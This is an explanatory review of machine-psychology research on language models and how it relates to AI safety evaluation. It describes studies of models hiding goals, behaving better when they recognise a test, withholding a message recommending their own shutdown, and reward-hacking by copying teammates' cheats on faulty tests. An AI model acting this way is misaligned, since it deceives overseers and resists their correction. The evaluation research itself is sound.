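A sparse autoencoder describes activity as a sum of separate features. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), which Schulz co-wrote, instead looks for recurring patterns across groups of neurons. The approach draws on the idea from psychology that people make sense of a long sequence by grouping its recurring parts into "chunks". Wu and colleagues propose that a trained network's activity also contains recurring patterns that mirror regularities in its training data.

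They define a chunk as a group of neurons $C$, an average pattern of activity $\bar{h}_C$, and a permitted deviation $\Delta$. The chunk is present whenever the group's current activity $h_C$ is close enough to the average:

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar{h}_C \rVert_2^2}{d} \leq \Delta$$

where $d$ is the total number of neurons being recorded.

The researchers used three methods to find chunks. In a tiny network with 12 units, trained on sequences of letters, they sorted each unit's activity into a few levels, wrote each network state as a string of digits, and merged strings that often appeared next to each other. In Llama 3 8B, they averaged the activity at each occurrence of a chosen word, such as "cheese", and kept the neurons that stayed near their average. The third method, which needs no chosen words, learned 2,000 typical activity patterns per layer as Llama processed Jane Austen's *Emma*.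 Some of these patterns corresponded to parts of speech.

The team then intervened on the chunks. In the tiny network, replacing the current state with one from another point in the sequence changed the next predicted letter as expected. In Llama, setting the neurons to their "cheese" pattern pushed the text toward cheese. Setting a word's neurons to zero could make Llama avoid the word, even when the prompt made it a natural choice.

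Chunks can therefore affect what a model writes, but the evidence from Llama is thin. For the main examples, Wu and colleagues found the chunks in one short passage about cheese, cake and cheesecake and tested them on another that was very similar. The chunks detected these words better than individual features from a ready-made autoencoder did, as expected, since each chunk combined many neurons selected for that word. They also don't describe zeroing an unrelated group of neurons in Llama as a control.

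For machine psychology, a bigger limitation is that a "cheese" chunk shows what a model is representing but not how it makes a choice. A more promising result is that the team also found chunks that were active in stories with a particular plot (someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts) but not in other stories. The method can apparently pick up something more abstract than a word, so it might also work for strategies in a game, but the paper's experiments didn't test this.

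### Are the features too fragile?

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, doubt that autoencoder features are reliable enough for safety work. They examined ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, whose features another language model had labeled. Some features worked well. One responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favorite drink.

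Other features did not match their labels. A feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A supposed climate change feature was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Amplifying features also had unpredictable effects. When a tennis feature was turned up slightly, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favorite sport, and it named tennis only at a higher setting. Turning up another coffee feature led the model to mention coffee at a strength of 5, tea at 6, and to write ungrammatical text at 8. These are selected examples, so they show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

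The objection about labels applies only partly to the TD study. Demircan and colleagues matched features to a calculated signal instead of relying on a written label, then tested what happened to behavior without those features. Ronge and colleagues recommend this kind of test and call switching features off the "gold standard" for measuring their influence. Setting a feature to zero also requires no choice of strength. The objection applies more to the multiplication by −10, because such a large change could disrupt later blocks for reasons unrelated to TD learning.

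But the Llama feature's correlation with the temporal-difference (TD) error is 0.58, so it may be tracking something that usually accompanies the error rather than the error itself. The two might separate only in another task. Demircan and colleagues say that their autoencoders are specific to each task and unsuitable for finding such signals in general.

Another risk is that a newly trained autoencoder would find different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists instability across random starting points among the method's known failures. Demircan and colleagues do not report retraining their autoencoders to check for this. The result on object names is safer because its correlational part also held without an autoencoder, but the lesion tests have no similar support.

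### From simple games to hidden goals

The group's work described here concerns learning in simple tasks or the representation of words and stories. None of it tested whether a model was deceiving anyone or hiding a goal. Safety researchers want interpretability largely for those cases, because a deceptive model might behave well in every test. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioral safety measures are not robust to such deception, but they are unsure whether current interpretability methods are good enough.

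The TD study's method would be hard to apply to hidden goals. Demircan and colleagues knew the rewards, so they could calculate the signal they were looking for at every step. Researchers have no such equation for a hidden goal, so it is unclear what they would match a feature against. They could train a model to have a known goal and then search for it, but a method that works in that case might not work for a goal that arose by accident. Schulz's group holds that dispositions, stable properties defined by what a system would do under given conditions, can be measured from behavior, so it does not think evaluation has to wait for better interpretability.

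## How does the program differ from safety evaluation, and what have alignment researchers taken from it?

Safety evaluators want to know whether an AI system could cause serious harm, and whether it would. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that could explain how to develop a bioweapon but refuses to. Schulz's group mostly asks how a model makes decisions and how closely it resembles people. The group's horizon task, for example, showed that GPT-3 lacks directed exploration. That is interesting for psychology, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 is dangerous, and the task wasn't designed to test that.

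### Behavioral alignment and safety alignment

The two fields also use the word "alignment" differently. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity between a model's behavior and people's. Safety researchers usually mean that a model complies with human preferences and values. The footnote that defines the paper's term describes the two meanings as distinct but related.

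The study uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many participants as the collection used to train Centaur. As with Centaur, a model's score is its average error, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to what a person did.

Suppose a participant says that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents. A model that gave this answer a probability of 60% scores 0.51 on that response, and one that gave it 5% scores 3.0 (these numbers are invented). The second model is worse at predicting this person, even though it may well be better at arithmetic.

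Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The post-trained models predicted people less well, by an average Cohen's *d* (a difference in standard deviations) of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These differences are very small, since psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

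The gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. This trend comes from one model family and may not hold for others.

Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty, which this score penalizes when people are erratic, therefore doesn't explain the decline alone. Further training doesn't always make models worse at predicting people, though. Centaur, which the group trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model on new tasks (*d* = 0.28), so the effect apparently depends on what the training rewards.

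This seems to contradict CogBench, where models trained with human feedback looked more human-like, but the two studies measured different things. CogBench compared ten summary measures, such as risk-taking, with those of an average person, and a model can match an average while predicting individual choices badly. CogBench also used older models, and the small gap in Qwen2 suggests that post-training may have reduced human-likeness less in older models. The newer study is stronger evidence about the effect of post-training itself because it compares each model with its own base version.

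None of this shows that post-training makes models less safe. People lie, hold grudges and sometimes help others do harm, and a model that predicted them perfectly would predict all of that. If post-training teaches a model to refuse a request that many people would grant, the model becomes less human-like and probably safer. Training that rewarded cheating could make a model less human-like and more dangerous. People may find human-like mistakes easier to anticipate, which would be one link between the two kinds of alignment, but Binz and colleagues did not test this.

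### Measuring what a model would do

The group's most direct work on evaluation is theoretical. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026, with Schulz as last author) argues that evaluators should measure dispositions. Fragility is an example of a disposition. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if hit hard enough. To measure fragility, one varies the force and records when the glass breaks.

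For an AI system, they want evaluators to estimate

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is the behavior of interest, $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and $\theta$ stands for the unobserved properties of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies $\pi$, and records how the probability of $v$ changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary.

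A capability is a disposition that depends on how demanding the task is. In the paper's example, $v$ is a correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and $\pi$ includes the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The evaluator might report the largest number of steps at which the system usually succeeds.

A propensity depends on incentives. The paper's example is honesty under pressure, although the behavior it describes is giving advice the system's rules forbid. Here $\pi$ includes how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. These features don't make the advice harder to write, but they may make the system more inclined to give it. Both examples are hypothetical, and Voudouris and colleagues report no data for either.

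They object to benchmarks mainly because an average hides this structure. Suppose a model gets 62.5% on a set of competition math problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of tea with odd indicators, such as tubes of unknown liquids with one mark each, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. If five of eight react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. The number would rise with hotter tea, but it would also change with the choice of indicators. Likewise, a math score doesn't show whether the model struggled with long calculations, abstract ideas or something else.

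More sophisticated statistics don't necessarily help. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability from the same table of right and wrong answers. When the method is used this way, a question counts as hard only because systems fail it, and a system's score can change when other systems are added to the comparison. Voudouris and colleagues include the group's own benchmark, metabench, among the work that infers difficulty from systems' answers in this way.

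They have a similar objection to red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A successful attack shows that the model can misbehave in one situation chosen for that purpose, but not how close it is to misbehaving elsewhere.

**Illustration (invented numbers).** Two models each face four levels of incentive to lie, with the same number of trials at each level.

| Incentive to lie | Model A lies | Model B lies |
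|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Weak | 10% | 0% |
| Moderate | 10% | 0% |
| Strong | 10% | 40% |
| **Average** | **10%** | **10%** |

The two models would score the same on a benchmark that reported only the average. But Model A lies equally often whatever the incentive, while Model B lies only when the incentive is strong. If 90% of real conversations offered no incentive and 10% a strong one, Model B would lie in 4% of them and Model A in 10%. If half offered a strong incentive, Model B would lie in 20%.

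Voudouris and colleagues call such measurement logically independent of interpretability, since one can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass breaks. This is right for the conditions an evaluator has tested, but the curve is a prediction for any others, and knowing the mechanism would give more reason to trust that prediction.

### Worst cases, dangerous tasks and recognizable tests

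Red-teaming is a poor way to measure a propensity, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know its worst behavior more than how its behavior changes with pressure. If one prompt reliably produces instructions for a weapon, malicious users have a strong reason to find and share it. Such prompts may also have little to do with incentives. Some jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safety training) would not fit naturally on a scale from weak to strong pressure.

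Evaluators may also have to act before they have good measurements. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like misbehavior in AI, such as deception, often claims more than its evidence supports. They accept that a simple demonstration of bad behavior can justify monitoring and follow-up work, but they object to presenting it as proof of an intention. For causal claims, they require controlled changes and tests of rival explanations, and the cause can be a feature of the prompt or something inside the model. An experiment that varies $\pi$ could meet this standard.

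A harder problem is that some behavior is too dangerous to test directly, such as giving a user a working virus. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying harmless tasks that share the relevant features with the dangerous one, then extrapolating. They compare this to estimating a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers can do that because others have broken many samples and worked out how behavior under a light load relates to the breaking point. No one has a comparable theory for dangerous requests. Whether a model reveals a surprise party might not predict whether it reveals a recipe for explosives, even when the urgency and the user are the same. Voudouris and colleagues themselves describe finding the shared features as the primary scientific challenge.

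Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to short written scenarios don't show how it will act as an agent that has tools, memory and many steps to complete. Their evidence includes studies in which models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. They are criticizing questionnaires, but the games Schulz's group uses have some of the same limits. Unlike a questionnaire, a bandit task gives the model feedback and makes its choices matter later in the game, though it still offers only two options and none of the clutter of a real workplace.

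Even a realistic test can fail if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves better than usual. In principle an evaluator could treat this recognition as another part of $\pi$, but evaluators can't directly set how suspicious a model is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest a partial check on any safety test: training a model to have a known bad propensity and seeing whether the test detects it. This could expose a test that measures nothing, but a model that hides its behavior better than the trained one could still pass.

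### Two safety studies with similar designs

Some safety researchers already vary the situation a model faces systematically. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an AI assistant selects important messages for a chief executive and can withhold a message recommending that the company shut the assistant down.

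They varied 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and people's. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior. From 628,653 samples of 23 models, they estimated each factor's effect with

$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\right)}$$

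where $b$ is a baseline and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$ at its current setting. This has the same form as the model of choices in the horizon task, and the factors play the role of $\pi$.

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This split depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the individual effects are more informative. Giving a model a goal and putting its goal in conflict with people's each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by roughly 1.5. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, although the cues about whether the action would work were often subtler than the cues about conflict.

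The study also shows how easily such experiments go wrong. The first versions of the environments typically produced no bad behavior, so the team revised them until some appeared. If researchers revise only the version with a threat, they select that exact version for its high rate of bad behavior, so removing the threat will probably lower the rate even if the threat was irrelevant. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore judged their revisions on random combinations of factors. This makes the comparisons fairer, but the team still adjusted the environments to bring out bad behavior.

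Another problem was that the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test, and some factors, including goal conflict, changed how often they did so. Changing the incentive could therefore also change the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and the two effects are hard to separate.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, presents the results as support for the claim that earlier incidents partly reflected genuine misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, and one of their cases supports that caution. In an environment about buying computer chips, goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models, but the behavior counted as "unsanctioned" was failing to send an email the user had asked for, and the models had often stopped to ask for clarification. Järviniemi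 and colleagues also say that they did not manage to build explicit models of how the systems make decisions, and that the field needs such models.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how AI agents influence one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass. Vaid told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' work.

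One experiment varied the number of teammates whose cheating the record showed as accepted. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

These are close to the curves that Voudouris and colleagues ask for. They show that most of the change comes with the first accepted cheat, which a single average would hide.

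They also complicate the distinction between capability and propensity. A teammate's cheat shows that the system tolerates cheating, which is an incentive, but it also shows how to cheat, which makes the task easier. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the code the same and changing only its label. When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

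The results varied a great deal between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents working on a second problem followed the rule. About 80% of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna, so many of the detailed findings may be specific to that model. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

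Like machine psychology, both studies change one feature at a time to separate rival explanations, but they examine a different kind of behavior. The group's repeated games also showed how a model responds to other players, but they measured cooperation and coordination, and the model had no rule to break.

### What alignment researchers cite

Four recent papers on safety or misalignment contain few citations to work by Schulz's group. Citations are better evidence of influence than similar methods, which don't show that safety researchers learned them from the group.

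The clearest use of the group's method is in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), which cites Binz and Schulz, along with two other sources, to support giving psychological tasks to language models. Han and colleagues compared what 12 models said about their own personalities with what the models did in tasks measuring risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the Schulz group's preference for tasks over self-reports. But Han and colleagues took their tasks from elsewhere, so they share only the general approach with Binz and Schulz.

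Vaid cites Binz and Schulz's GPT-3 study once, in passing, for the point that language models reproduce some patterns of human judgment. The citation supports the expectation that agents will follow a group as people do, but Vaid's experiments draw mainly on research into social influence and on an existing benchmark for reward hacking. Neither Järviniemi and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues cite anything by Schulz's group. None of the four papers builds on a specific finding about exploration, belief updating or cooperation.

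These four papers therefore make little use of the group's work, although they are too few to measure the group's influence on the whole field. The AISI study can't have taken its design from the group's measurement paper, because Järviniemi and Makins registered their plan in 2025 and the measurement paper dates from February 2026.

The resemblance more likely comes from a common source. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive scientist at Oxford, and colleagues criticized research on AI "scheming" for relying on anecdotes and lacking proper controls. Järviniemi and colleagues say that this critique influenced their methods, and thank Summerfield for conversations that helped shape the project. Voudouris and colleagues cite the same critique, and Summerfield is also one of the many co-authors of the group's post-training paper.
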